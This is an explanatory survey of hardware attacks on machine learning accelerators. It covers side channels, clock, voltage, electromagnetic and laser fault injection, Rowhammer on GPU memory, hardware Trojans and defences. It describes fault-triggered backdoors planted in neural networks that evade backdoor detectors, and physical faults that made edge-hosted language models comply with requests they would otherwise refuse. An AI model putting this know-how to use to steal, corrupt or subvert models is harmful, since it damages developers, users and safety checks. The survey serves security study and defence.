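# Hardware attacks on machine learning accelerators: computing logic, caches and DRAM

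## What is inside a machine learning accelerator, and what can an attacker gain from it?

A machine learning accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), which are the best known, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the small chips that run models inside cameras, cars and robots. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training. Running the trained network on a new input, called inference, means multiplying the input by the weights and adding up the products, layer after layer. Hardware attacks exploit how the chip and its memory behave during this process. The circuits draw power, take time, emit electromagnetic radiation, serve several users at once and occasionally store a wrong bit. An attacker can use these effects to copy a model, read what its users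 typed, make it give wrong answers or shut it down.

The attacks target three parts of the machine. The computing logic is the circuitry that multiplies and adds. Caches and scratchpads are small, fast memories on the same silicon die that keep data close to this circuitry. DRAM is the large main memory outside the processor die that holds the weights.

### The chips

*Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, by Naghibijouybari, Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh, sorts accelerators into GPUs, FPGAs and chips built for one domain. A discrete GPU is a separate device connected to the main processor (the CPU) by a link called PCIe, while an integrated GPU shares a die with the CPU. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. The domain-specific chips include TPUs in data centres and neural processing units (NPUs) next to the CPU in phones.

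An NVIDIA GPU contains dozens of processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each of which runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Each multiprocessor has its own L1 cache, and all of them share a larger L2 cache and the DRAM behind it. When a program reads data, the hardware automatically keeps a copy in cache in case the program needs it again. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements on one consumer card, the RTX 3090, of about 20 nanoseconds for a read from L1, 100 from L2 and 300 from DRAM. Because of these differences, a program that times its own reads can work out where the data came from, and so whether another program has pushed its data out of a shared cache.

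TPUs organise the arithmetic as a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units. Each unit receives a number from one neighbour, multiplies it by a weight, adds the product to a running sum and passes the results on at the next clock tick. Each number read from memory is therefore used in a whole row of multiplications. Such chips usually have scratchpads instead of the caches a GPU relies on, and explicit instructions planned in advance fill these scratchpads. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) describe the movement of data through such accelerators as regular and predetermined in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

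Edge chips run models outside the data centre, often where strangers have physical access to them. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the components of one family, NVIDIA's Jetson boards. The CPU and GPU are on a single system-on-chip, each with its own caches. Both reach memory through a shared path of address translation, an on-chip network and a memory controller. The DRAM is in separate packages on the board around the chip.

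### One request, from disk to answer

When an application that runs a language model on such a board starts, it copies the model's weights from the drive into DRAM, typically once, and they stay there. Software splits the user's text prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The memory controller then fetches the first layer's weights from DRAM. They pass through the caches to the GPU's arithmetic units, which multiply them with the token's numbers and sum the products. The GPU writes the results, the layer's activations, back to memory and reads them again as the input of the second layer. After the last layer, the GPU has a score for every possible next token.

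The GPU answers a prompt in two phases. In the prefill phase, as Horvath and colleagues explain, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. Despite its name, the KV cache is a data structure, not a hardware cache, and most of it normally lies in DRAM. In the decoding phase, the GPU produces the answer one token at a time and reuses the KV cache at every step.

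DRAM features in so many of the attacks partly because models are too large to fit in on-chip memory. A model with one billion weights at two bytes each fills 2 gigabytes, while on-chip memories hold megabytes. For a single user, an ordinary model of that size therefore sends roughly 2 gigabytes across the memory bus for every token it generates, giving anyone who can watch or disturb the bus a new chance each time. Errors in memory also last, because the chip loads the weights into DRAM once and reuses the result of the prefill at every later step, so a fault in either affects every step that follows.

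### How DRAM works

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. Cells form rows, and rows form banks. According to Lin and colleagues, the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, has 12 DRAM chips around its processor, and each memory channel has 16 banks of 16,000 to 32,000 rows, with 1 to 2 kilobytes per row.

To read or write even one cell, the controller must first activate the cell's row, which moves the contents of the entire row into a buffer that the bank's rows share. The controller reads or writes the part it wants there, and must close that row before it opens another in the same bank. Activations in the same bank must be at least about 45 nanoseconds apart.

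The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away, so the memory controller has to restore it. In GDDR6, the controller issues a refresh command on average at least every 1.9 microseconds. Each command renews some of the rows, and a full round typically takes 16 or 32 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues worked out a period of 22 milliseconds for the A6000. Rowhammer flips bits in one row by activating its neighbours very often, and the attacker has to flip them before that row's next refresh restores the charge.

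These machines use four families of DRAM. DDR serves the CPU, and LPDDR, a low-power version, is used with phone and edge chips. GDDR chips sit around the processor on consumer and workstation GPUs and on some server GPUs. HBM, found only on server GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, is a stack of memory dies in the same package as the processor. Inside the die, all four families work in much the same way, with rows that are activated and refreshed.

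An attacker with the right equipment can tap traffic to separate memory packages where it crosses the circuit board, but HBM leaves no such wires exposed. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU security designs therefore trust HBM as they do on-chip memory. The lack of exposed wires doesn't protect the memory cells from disturbance, though, and researchers with special test equipment have measured how many activations it takes to flip bits in HBM2, an earlier generation.

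### What an attacker can take, spoil or stop

Security engineers sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three carry over to models.

Confidentiality protects both the developer and the user of a model. The developer wants to keep the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and the weights secret, because copying them can save a competitor a lot of money. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4. The user wants to keep the input private, and often the output too. For example, if a medical classifier labels a patient's scan with a disease, an attacker who learns the label knows the diagnosis even without seeing the scan.

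A model has integrity when it computes what its developer intended, with the weights the developer released and the input the user sent. A crude breach lowers accuracy overall, and somebody will probably notice. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* (Rahaman, Paria and colleagues) also lists targeted misclassification, in which the network errs on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is a related breach, in which hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

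Availability means that valid requests get an answer in time. An attacker can prevent this by crashing the accelerator, flooding it with work or draining the device's battery. For a chatbot, a missing answer is an annoyance and a cost. Lee and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where it does physical harm.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's capabilities depend first on their position. Four positions recur in the literature: co-tenant, malicious host, person with physical access and supplier.

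A co-tenant runs programs on the same machine as the victim, with an ordinary user's rights. Naghibijouybari and colleagues describe three ways an attacker can gain this access: an app the victim installs, rented capacity on the same cloud machine, and a web page that uses the visitor's accelerator through the browser.

In the cloud, how much the two tenants share depends on how the provider divides the GPU. The simplest method is time-slicing, which needs no special hardware. The GPU switches rapidly between the users' programs, giving each the whole chip for a moment. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, users who share a GPU this way have no memory or fault isolation from each other, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives much the same warning. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* describes the mechanism more favorably, as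 having software-level isolation of address spaces, performance and errors, but no limit on how much memory each job may take.

The accounts are compatible on memory. Separate address spaces stop one program from simply reading another's data, but both programs' data still lie in the same DRAM banks, which is all the attack in *GPUHammer* requires. The accounts conflict on errors, and NVIDIA's wording is the safer guide for one important class, memory errors that the GPU detects but cannot correct. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when recent NVIDIA workstation GPUs detect such an error, they abort every running program and stay unusable until someone resets them.

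NVIDIA's hardware alternative is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions. NVIDIA specifies that each partition has its own slice of the L2 cache, its own memory controllers and its own address lines to the DRAM, so that one tenant's traffic does not slow another's. NVIDIA introduced MIG with its Ampere generation and also offers it on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. A third method, the Multi-Process Service (MPS), runs several programs on the GPU at the same time with software limits on resources. Google Cloud recommends MPS for cooperating processes and warns that its memory protection is weaker. Providers can also combine the methods, for instance by time-slicing inside a MIG partition, so a service that uses MIG may still place several customers in the same partition.

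The malicious host controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. This attacker may be the machine's owner or an intruder who has gained the owner's rights. Lee and colleagues point out that whoever controls the CPU can potentially read the accelerator's work without attacking the accelerator, because the CPU sends it that work. Confidential computing is designed to keep this attacker out by running the work in an encrypted and isolated environment.

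Physical access allows a person to attach probes, tap a bus, remove memory chips or disturb a circuit from outside. Edge devices are obvious targets because they stand in public places or belong to the attacker. Horvath and colleagues used physical access, with no rights on the device, to make language models on Jetson boards comply with requests that the models would otherwise refuse. Bigger machines also have exposed wires. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes attack, which extracts entire models from the unencrypted PCIe traffic between a GPU and its host.

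A malicious supplier can attack before the chip is delivered. Designers buy circuit blocks from third parties and send the finished design to an outside foundry. At either stage, somebody could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that the original designer does not know about.

An attacker's position limits the choice of technique less than it used to. Measuring a chip's power draw once required a probe on the board, but some systems now report power through a software interface. On an FPGA shared by several users, one user can build a circuit that senses or disturbs the supply voltage of a neighboring user's circuit. Lee and colleagues conclude that on-chip attacks are a concern in the cloud as well as on edge devices.

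### Watching, disturbing and knowing

Most of the attacks in the later sections use side channels or fault injection. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secret data from an unintended signal that depends on it, such as timing, power draw, electromagnetic radiation or the pattern of memory traffic. In fault injection, the attacker pushes the hardware outside its normal operating conditions to cause a wrong computation or change a bit. Attackers can do this with unstable clocks or supply voltages, electromagnetic pulses, lasers or, in the case of Rowhammer, software.

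Attackers usually use side channels to steal information and faults to corrupt results, but they can sometimes also use faults to deduce the weights, by comparing a chip's correct output with its output under a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues count fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack when its purpose is to extract information. They add that such attacks often leave detectable traces, whereas passive observation leaves few.

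The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as their equipment. A white-box attacker already knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither. Many published attacks fall in between. For example, attacks that recover weights from power traces usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the inputs. Some fault attacks assume full knowledge of the weights, because the attacker has to calculate in advance which bit flips will do the most harm. White-box results may therefore be highly relevant to a product built on a model that anyone can download, but have little bearing on a proprietary model in a data centre.

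### How a neural network differs from a cipher

Researchers developed many of these techniques against encryption chips, where the attacker wants a short secret key. Lee and colleagues give five reasons for caution in applying the old results directly to neural networks, and most of them make the attacker's work harder.

An accelerator's control flow is regular. Programs on ordinary processors often branch, so their running time depends on the data. On some microcontrollers, for example, the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, takes a different time for negative and positive inputs. A dedicated circuit can compute ReLU in a fixed number of cycles whatever the input, so an attacker who measures its timing learns little beyond how long a whole layer took.

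Mohammadi and colleagues describe nearly the opposite, execution that is "dynamic and irregular", where variable input sizes, mixed precision, compiler optimisations and scheduling all add noise to the signal. The two surveys mostly cover different machines. Lee and colleagues write about dedicated inference chips, while Mohammadi and colleagues also include CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs. Precise timing is hard to exploit in either case, because the signal is flat in one and noisy in the other. But regular execution can still help an attacker, because each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, and this repeating order lets an observer of the traffic see where one layer ends and another begins.

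Parallelism is the next obstacle. A cipher chip may handle a few bytes of the secret at a time, but an accelerator runs many multiplications at once, each with its own weight and input. A probe over the accelerator picks up their combined signal, and an attacker who does not know how the chip schedules the multiplications has trouble telling them apart.

A model's weights also contain far more secret data than a cipher key. Ciphers commonly use keys of 128 or 256 bits, while one billion weights at 16 bits each come to 16 billion bits, or 125 million times the shorter key. Recovering all of them through a side channel is so laborious that many attackers aim for the model's architecture or the class of the user's input instead. If an attacker can read the memory directly, the amount of data only makes the copying take longer.

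The value of a partly stolen network is also harder to judge than that of a partly stolen key. An attacker who is missing a few bits of a key can try the possibilities. For networks, the evidence is mixed. Attackers who recovered only an approximate architecture have reached an accuracy similar to the original's after some fine-tuning, but several proposed defences encrypt only the most important weights, on the grounds that a copy without them performs much worse.

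Neural networks, unlike ciphers, tolerate random noise. One wrong bit in a key spoils everything the chip encrypts with it. A network with small random errors in its weights generally works about as well as before, and chip designers rely on this when they use approximate arithmetic. An attacker who wants to do damage must therefore search for the most harmful bits to flip. The known exception is the leading exponent bit of a floating-point weight. The exponent sets the number's magnitude, so flipping that one bit can turn a modest weight into an enormous one.

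Finally, neural networks have no standard algorithm for an attacker to compare against. Every detail of the AES cipher is public except the key, so for each guess at part of the key, an attacker can calculate what the chip should be doing and check the prediction against the measured power. Networks differ in architecture, numerical precision and which weights are zero, so a black-box attacker has to recover all of these before starting the comparison. This is hardly an obstacle if the model's weights are published.

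### What each part of the machine can yield

The table compares the three surfaces by the five things an attacker may want. The PCIe result comes from the Hermes attack, and the GPU crashes are those Lin and colleagues caused in *GPUThor*. The rest comes from the surveys by Lee and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues.

| | Computing logic | Caches and other on-chip memory | DRAM and the traffic to it |
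|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Number and shape of layers, from power draw or radiation | Layer structure, from the timing of shared caches | Layer boundaries and sizes, from addresses and timing, even if the data are encrypted |
| **Weights** | Some, under restrictive conditions | Possible by direct readout, which researchers have shown on general-purpose processors | Whole models, from memory chips or unencrypted PCIe traffic |
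| **User data** | Outlines of simple images | Model outputs, on CPUs | Potentially anything that lies there unencrypted |
| **Wrong output** | Yes, through clock or voltage disturbances and Trojans | Bit flips from lasers or electromagnetic pulses | Bit flips from Rowhammer, lasers or electromagnetic pulses |
| **Outage** | Trojans that drain the battery | No example in the two surveys | GPU crashes, even with error correction on |
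| **Access needed** | Physical access or a place in the supply chain; on shared FPGAs, a co-tenant | Co-tenant for timing; physical access for readout and faults | Co-tenant for Rowhammer; physical access for the rest |

The evidence behind the table's cells varies greatly in strength, and the row for weights is the most contested. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt to read weights off a commercial edge accelerator that did not entirely succeed even on very basic networks. Mohammadi and colleagues report that BarraCUDA, an attack on NVIDIA GPUs through their electromagnetic emissions, recovers the weights of convolutional layers (typical of image models) at high precision. Their survey describes cache attacks on CPUs as recovering "architecture and parameters" in one passage but only the structure of the network in another, so the table follows the weaker claim.

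NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. ECC stores extra bits with which memory can repair or detect a few flips. With ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues still crashed an A6000 GPU about once an hour on average. They also used flipped bits to go from an ordinary user's rights to control of the system. This attack lets a co-tenant gain a malicious host's access, so the table's last row gives only the access needed at the start.

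Much of the evidence comes from small networks, FPGA prototypes and a limited range of NVIDIA hardware. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found that most work on checking accelerators for security flaws had focused on GPUs, with little on TPUs and none yet on specialised language-model chips such as Groq's. A lack of published attacks on those chips is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

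## How can the computing logic be made to compute wrongly?

The circuits that multiply and add give correct results only if their signals settle before the next tick of the clock. An attacker who shortens the time between ticks, or slows the signals down, can make a chip store a wrong number without changing the program or the model's stored weights. Errors can also come from the chip itself, if someone added a malicious circuit to the design or the factory shipped a defective part.

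### Missing the clock's deadline

A digital chip works in steps. At each rising edge of the clock signal, small storage elements called registers release the bits they hold. These bits travel through logic gates, such as those of a multiplier, to the next set of registers, which store whatever is at their inputs when the next edge arrives. The outputs of the gates keep changing until the slowest signal has passed through, so the designer has to choose a clock period long enough for it:

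T ≥ t_register + t_logic + t_setup

Here T is the clock period, t_register is the time a register takes to output its bit, t_logic is the longest delay through the gates, and t_setup is the time a bit must be stable before the clock edge.

Suppose a multiplier runs at 300 megahertz, so that T is 3.33 nanoseconds, and the three delays are 0.2, 2.7 and 0.1 nanoseconds. They total 3.0 nanoseconds, leaving 0.33 to spare. If an attacker shortens one cycle to 2.5 nanoseconds, the clock edge comes half a nanosecond too early and the registers store a half-finished product. A dip in the supply voltage has the same effect, because gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. A dip that lengthens the logic delay by 15% brings the total to 3.4 nanoseconds, just over T. The next cycle may be normal, and nothing in the circuit signals an error.

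In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) examined what a circuit stores when this happens. They fed 10,000 random inputs to the dedicated arithmetic blocks of an FPGA and briefly lowered the voltage during each computation. Some of the wrong outputs were the correct result for the previous input, because the new result was not ready, while others had no recognisable pattern. With the strongest disturbance, nearly every computation went wrong. These blocks are easy targets partly because designers often run them at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves them less time to spare.

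### Clock, voltage, electromagnetic pulse and laser

Attackers have four main ways to cause such faults. The table compares what each requires and how finely an attacker can aim it.

| Method | Access | Precision | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clock glitch** | The clock network, through a pin, software that controls the clock generator, or a Trojan | Single clock cycles | A board that generates the faulty clock |
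| **Voltage glitch** | The supply line, power-management software, or a place on the same FPGA | A short time window, but everything on the same supply | An inexpensive glitching board, or only software |
| **Electromagnetic pulse** | A probe close to the chip, without contact | A short time window and a small area of the chip | A pulse generator, a probe and a positioning stage |
| **Laser** | The bare silicon, after removal of the package | Down to individual bits | Specialised laboratory instruments |

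Clock glitches produce the most repeatable faults. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, cites experiments in which precisely timed clock glitches reproduced the same fault every time. However, *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes that clock glitches are harder to deploy than voltage glitches because the attacker has to reach the network that distributes the clock. Many circuit boards have capacitors that smooth out a voltage dip before it reaches the chip. An electromagnetic pulse bypasses them by acting on the chip directly.

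Some of the first fault attacks on neural networks used lasers. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) reviews early laser attacks that made a small microcontroller skip instructions in the activation functions. These attacks needed between 5 and 15 faults to have an effect and worked less well on networks with more neurons. The paper also describes an electromagnetic attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial edge accelerator. The attackers treated the device as a black box, and 21% of their pulses produced repeatable misclassifications.

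### Glitching the clock of an FPGA accelerator

Neural networks tolerate random noise, so the attacker has to time the fault well. In *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* (2020), Liu, Chang and colleagues timed glitches in the clock of an FPGA running ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They made the model misclassify every test image with a glitch injection of no more than 1.7%. This was a white-box attack, because they needed the details of the model and the inputs.

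An error at the end of the computation is more likely to change the answer than one in the middle, because no later layers can absorb it. In the final step, called argmax, the accelerator compares the scores of all possible classes and picks the highest. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, changed the answer of an image classifier on an FPGA with a single clock glitch at this step. They call the attack targeted, but in a narrower sense than usual. The attacker chooses which class the hardware skips, which removes the correct label from the comparison, but does not choose which label wins instead.

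Attackers have also had some success in choosing which class the accelerator predicts. Ordonez and Yang, whose 2024 attack Hommes and colleagues also review, steered predictions towards several classes by exploiting the fixed order in which an FPGA accelerator computes the scores of its last layer. An attacker can find the right moment to interfere by trial and error on the running accelerator, without knowing the model. However, all the clock attacks on FPGA accelerators in the review assume that the attacker knows the hardware design and can modify the clock inside the chip, and somebody with that much access to a deployed product has many other ways to sabotage it.

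### Voltage attacks by a neighbour on the same FPGA

Two tenants on one FPGA have separate circuits but share the network that distributes power across the chip. A malicious tenant can fill their part of the chip with circuits that do nothing useful and draw a lot of current. When these circuits all switch on together, the voltage also drops in the victim's part of the chip, and the victim's signals arrive late. The attacker doesn't need physical access or access to the victim's data.

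Luo and colleagues tested this on a small development board, a PYNQ-Z1, in place of a cloud FPGA. The victim was LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 96.17%. The attacker knew nothing about the model and saw neither its inputs nor its outputs, but timed the strikes using a sensor circuit in the attacker's part of the chip, which detected the voltage ripples of each layer. The power-wasting circuit took up about 15% of the chip's logic. Accuracy fell most, by 14%, after 4,500 strikes on the second convolutional layer. The same number of strikes at random moments reduced accuracy much less.

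The first fully connected layer ran longest, which left more time for strikes, but it lost less accuracy than the second convolutional layer. Luo and colleagues attribute this difference to the two kinds of fault. A fully connected layer adds up a long series of products, so a product that arrives a cycle late can still enter the sum. Convolutional layers involve more multiplications and probably suffer more of the random faults, which later additions don't correct.

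Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Dup*, used the same kind of voltage drop to disrupt the transfer of weights from DRAM to the chip. If a group of weights arrives late, the receiving circuit reads the previous group a second time and stores the duplicate in the wrong place. The weights in DRAM stay intact, but the accelerator computes with a damaged copy. This attack needs far fewer faults than one on the multipliers, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times for a single image.

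On the FPGA prototype, duplicating one group of weights was enough to lower the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, from 70.79% to 0.19%. Attacking ResNet-50 took 175 duplicated groups. The damage depended almost entirely on which weights were duplicated. On another classifier, VGG-11, 100 random duplications lowered the accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%, while 77 well-chosen ones lowered it to 10.94%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

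These figures come from an attacker who has a copy of the model and searches it in advance for the most damaging weights. Rakin and colleagues also ran a black-box version, which tries faults on the victim's accelerator and keeps those that do the most harm. After 26 duplications, ResNet-50 misclassified every image of an ostrich, but its overall accuracy also fell to 46.96%, which its owner would probably notice. The search is slow because it goes through 100 rounds of trial faults for each duplication, and the FPGA needed 588 milliseconds per image. Even with one image per round, finding 26 duplications would take about 25 minutes. The attacker must also see the model's output scores and know when the chip is loading weights.

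In a different experiment, however, an FPGA accelerator that classified ImageNet photographs kept its full accuracy under the strongest voltage attack the experimenters could mount, as long as it ran at its safe operating frequency. It had enough timing margin to run 1.18 to 1.31 times faster without losing accuracy. The damage a neighbour can do therefore depends on how close the victim's designer has set the clock to the circuit's maximum speed.

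The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker can share an FPGA with the victim. Both attacks require the two to run circuits on it at the same time, which Rakin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that cloud providers did not yet allow. A provider that did allow it could inspect each customer's circuit before loading it. Design tools already flag the simplest power-wasting circuits, which contain a self-oscillating loop, but both teams built variants that pass the check. To catch these, a provider would have to look for high power draw in general, which many legitimate circuits also have.

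### Faults through a GPU's power management

Customers cannot add circuits to a GPU, but software can change its voltage and clock frequency. GPUs do this constantly to save power when there is little work and to run faster when there is a lot. The technique, dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, is safe only if the voltage is always high enough for the frequency. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Lightning*, found that NVIDIA's driver let them combine frequencies and voltages freely on three consumer GPUs. A high frequency and a low voltage, each within its permitted range, could together cause timing faults.

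The attacker in *Lightning* is a malicious host. A security layer stops the host from reading the customer's memory, but the host still controls the GPU driver. An ordinary co-tenant lacks that control because changing the driver's settings requires administrator rights.

Random faults achieved little. On a GeForce GTX 1650, they lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by between 1.9 and 6.8 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for the intermediate results that matter most. They took each number that the network computes on its way to an answer and estimated how much a fault in it would raise the loss, which is the measure of error used in training. For a number with n bits, the score is

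S = (ΔL₁ + ΔL₂ + … + ΔLₙ) / n

where ΔLⱼ is the change in loss when bit j flips. They average over all the bits because a voltage fault cannot be aimed at one bit in particular. They then timed up to ten faults per inference to hit the numbers with the highest scores.

Choosing the targets separately for each input reduced average accuracy across all the models and GPUs to 30.8%, and using one set of targets for all inputs reduced it to 37.2%. The worst case was LeNet-5 on the GTX 1650, which fell from 98.2% to 19.9%. Attempts to make a model read one handwritten digit as another chosen digit succeeded 67.9% of the time. The reported success rate of adversarial examples, which alter the input image instead, is about 98%.

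The attacker needs a copy of the victim's model to compute the scores, even though the attack itself never reads the customer's memory. The experiments show that isolating memory does not protect a computation from whoever controls the power supply. They used small networks on laptop and desktop GPUs, with software containers in place of a secure cloud, so they don't establish how a current data-centre GPU would behave. Qiu and colleagues propose that the GPU hardware enforce safe pairs of voltage and frequency, because a malicious host can bypass a limit that exists only in the driver.

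### A fault as the trigger of a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues use a physical fault to trigger a backdoor they have already planted in the model, whereas in the attacks described so far the fault itself does the damage. This method lets the attacker choose the output freely, which most earlier physical attacks did not allow.

The target is an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller that runs small neural networks in embedded devices. The attacker first uses an identical chip to find a fault that reliably changes one byte to a known, unusually high value. The byte is part of either the input image or a feature map, the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The attacker then builds a model that gives a chosen answer whenever that byte has that value, either by adding manipulated examples to the training data or by editing the weights of a trained model. Once installed on the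 device, the model works normally until the attacker brings a probe close to the chip and injects the fault while the model is running.

Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended byte in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the network and the operation under attack. Voltage glitches did so in about 32% of attempts on the input image and in 99.9% to 100% of attempts on the convolutional layers. Once the byte had changed, the backdoor worked 100% of the time on the device in every configuration.

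A low success rate per pulse does little to stop an attacker who can try again. When Hommes and colleagues aimed electromagnetic pulses at a single multiply-and-add instruction, 13% of the pulses succeeded. The first success came after a median of 6 attempts, and within 10 attempts in 76% of cases. Repeated attempts are less useful against a device that makes many decisions in a row. Hommes and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but a car's camera captures the same sign in many frames, and the attacker would have to corrupt enough of them to change what the car does.

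Software that scans models for backdoors mostly looks for a suspicious pattern in the input, but a fault in the computing logic can trigger a backdoor without changing the input. Hommes and colleagues tested four such detectors. On a model trained to recognise handwritten digits, all four found the backdoor when its trigger was in the input image, but only one found it when the trigger was in the second convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three found it when the trigger was in the input and none when it was in the convolutional layer. They adapted one detector to inject the expected fault during its test. It then found the backdoor almost every time, but it also rejected nearly all harmless inputs.

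The attacker must tamper with the model before it is installed and later get close to the device. In their experiments, Hommes and colleagues also added code that signalled when the targeted operation began, a signal that a real attacker would lack. They argue that an attacker could instead detect the moment from the chip's emissions, but they left testing this to future work.

### Hardware Trojans

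A hardware Trojan is a circuit permanently added to a chip, with two parts called the trigger and the payload. The trigger responds to a chosen condition, such as a particular value on a bus, a count of operations or a pattern in an image. The payload then changes a result, leaks data or shuts something down. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (2021) presents a Trojan designed for neural-network accelerators. Its trigger still works when the input is noisy or preprocessed, and its payload can cause either general misclassification or a chosen wrong answer.

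Who can find the Trojan depends on when it is inserted. If it arrives in a circuit block from an outside supplier, it is present in the design files, where the chip company can look for it before manufacture. If the foundry adds it, the design files are clean, so the company has to examine finished chips, for example by comparing images of the silicon with the intended layout or by measuring whether a chip draws slightly more power than it should. Imaging destroys the chips examined. Power measurements can easily miss small Trojans, because their effect can be smaller than the normal variation between chips.

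Ordinary functional tests miss Trojans because attackers design the trigger to be rare. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Trojans are even harder to detect when the chip runs neural networks, because engineers usually judge an accelerator by a model's accuracy on normal inputs, and a Trojan that responds only to a special image leaves that accuracy unchanged.

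In design verification, engineers write down a property that should always hold, such as "only privileged software can change this setting", and use simulation or mathematical proof to look for violations. Language models can now draft many of these properties and tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) applies an automated workflow of this kind to one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The module receives configuration requests and passes them on to other parts of the accelerator. In simulation, it accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had the right to make them, and 30 visibly reached their destination.

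The flaw was a missing access check, not a Trojan, and it may be harmless if another part of the chip filters requests first. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that real products are exploitable. Verification can find such a flaw before manufacture, when a repair is still cheap, but it checks only the properties that somebody thought to write down, and a Trojan's author will try to violate one that nobody specified.

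Researchers built the accelerator Trojans in the literature as demonstrations. There is no well-documented case of one in a commercial accelerator. Because tests easily miss Trojans, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that commercial accelerators are free of them than it would be for an ordinary defect, but it does mean that nobody can quantify the risk.

### Wrong results from defective chips

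Faults can also be accidental. Some chips pass every test but leave the factory with a slight flaw, or develop one with age, and then compute wrongly for certain inputs or at certain temperatures. If the chip raises no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. As in a glitch attack, the physical cause can be a signal that arrives slightly too late.

Large training runs are particularly exposed because thousands of accelerators train one model and combine their results after each step, so a wrong number from one chip can enter the weights on all of them. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on roughly 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is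 one every nine days, close to Google's estimate, or about one per 400 years of a single GPU's work. Both figures are a few years old, and Meta's includes only detected cases.

Such defects provide cover for an attacker, since an operator who finds a wrong result in a large cluster has good reason to suspect a faulty chip first. But a defective chip tends to fail again on the same computation, while a second chip gets it right. Google's engineers used this to find faulty hardware, by replaying computations that should give identical results each time. An error caused by a glitch does not recur when the engineer repeats the computation.

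### Detecting a wrong result

A chip can use sensors to detect the disturbance, or it can check the result. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) sorts clock glitches into extra pulses, missing pulses, pulses of the wrong length and shifts in timing. It also includes voltage, electromagnetic and temperature disturbances, all of which change how long signals take. Some of these disturbances affect only a small region, so it helps to distribute monitors over the chip.

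A sensor that measures only voltage has trouble distinguishing an attack from normal operation. When Rakin and colleagues recorded the voltage on their FPGA, the attack never caused larger dips than the victim's own network did, and most of its dips were smaller. A monitor that checks whether signals arrive on time avoids this problem because a late signal is a fault whatever its cause.

The simplest way to check a result is to compute it twice and compare. This roughly doubles the work, and it fails if the same fault occurs both times. Hommes and colleagues tested a variant that adds a different random number to the data in each run and subtracts it afterwards. They protected the operation that copies the input image this way, then injected 500 electromagnetic pulses. The check raised an alarm in 21.4% of cases, and no attack got through. Two pulses in quick succession could still defeat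 it in principle, but their equipment could not recharge fast enough to produce them. Protecting the multiply-and-add instruction the same way would turn one instruction into ten, so the model would run about ten times slower.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's work, and engineers have known since the 1980s a way to check it that takes much less computation. Suppose the accelerator multiplies two matrices A and B to get C. If you add up the rows of A and multiply the resulting row by B, you must get the sum of the rows of C. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to (62, 72). The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by B also gives (62, 72). If a fault turns the 50 into 51, the sums no longer match.

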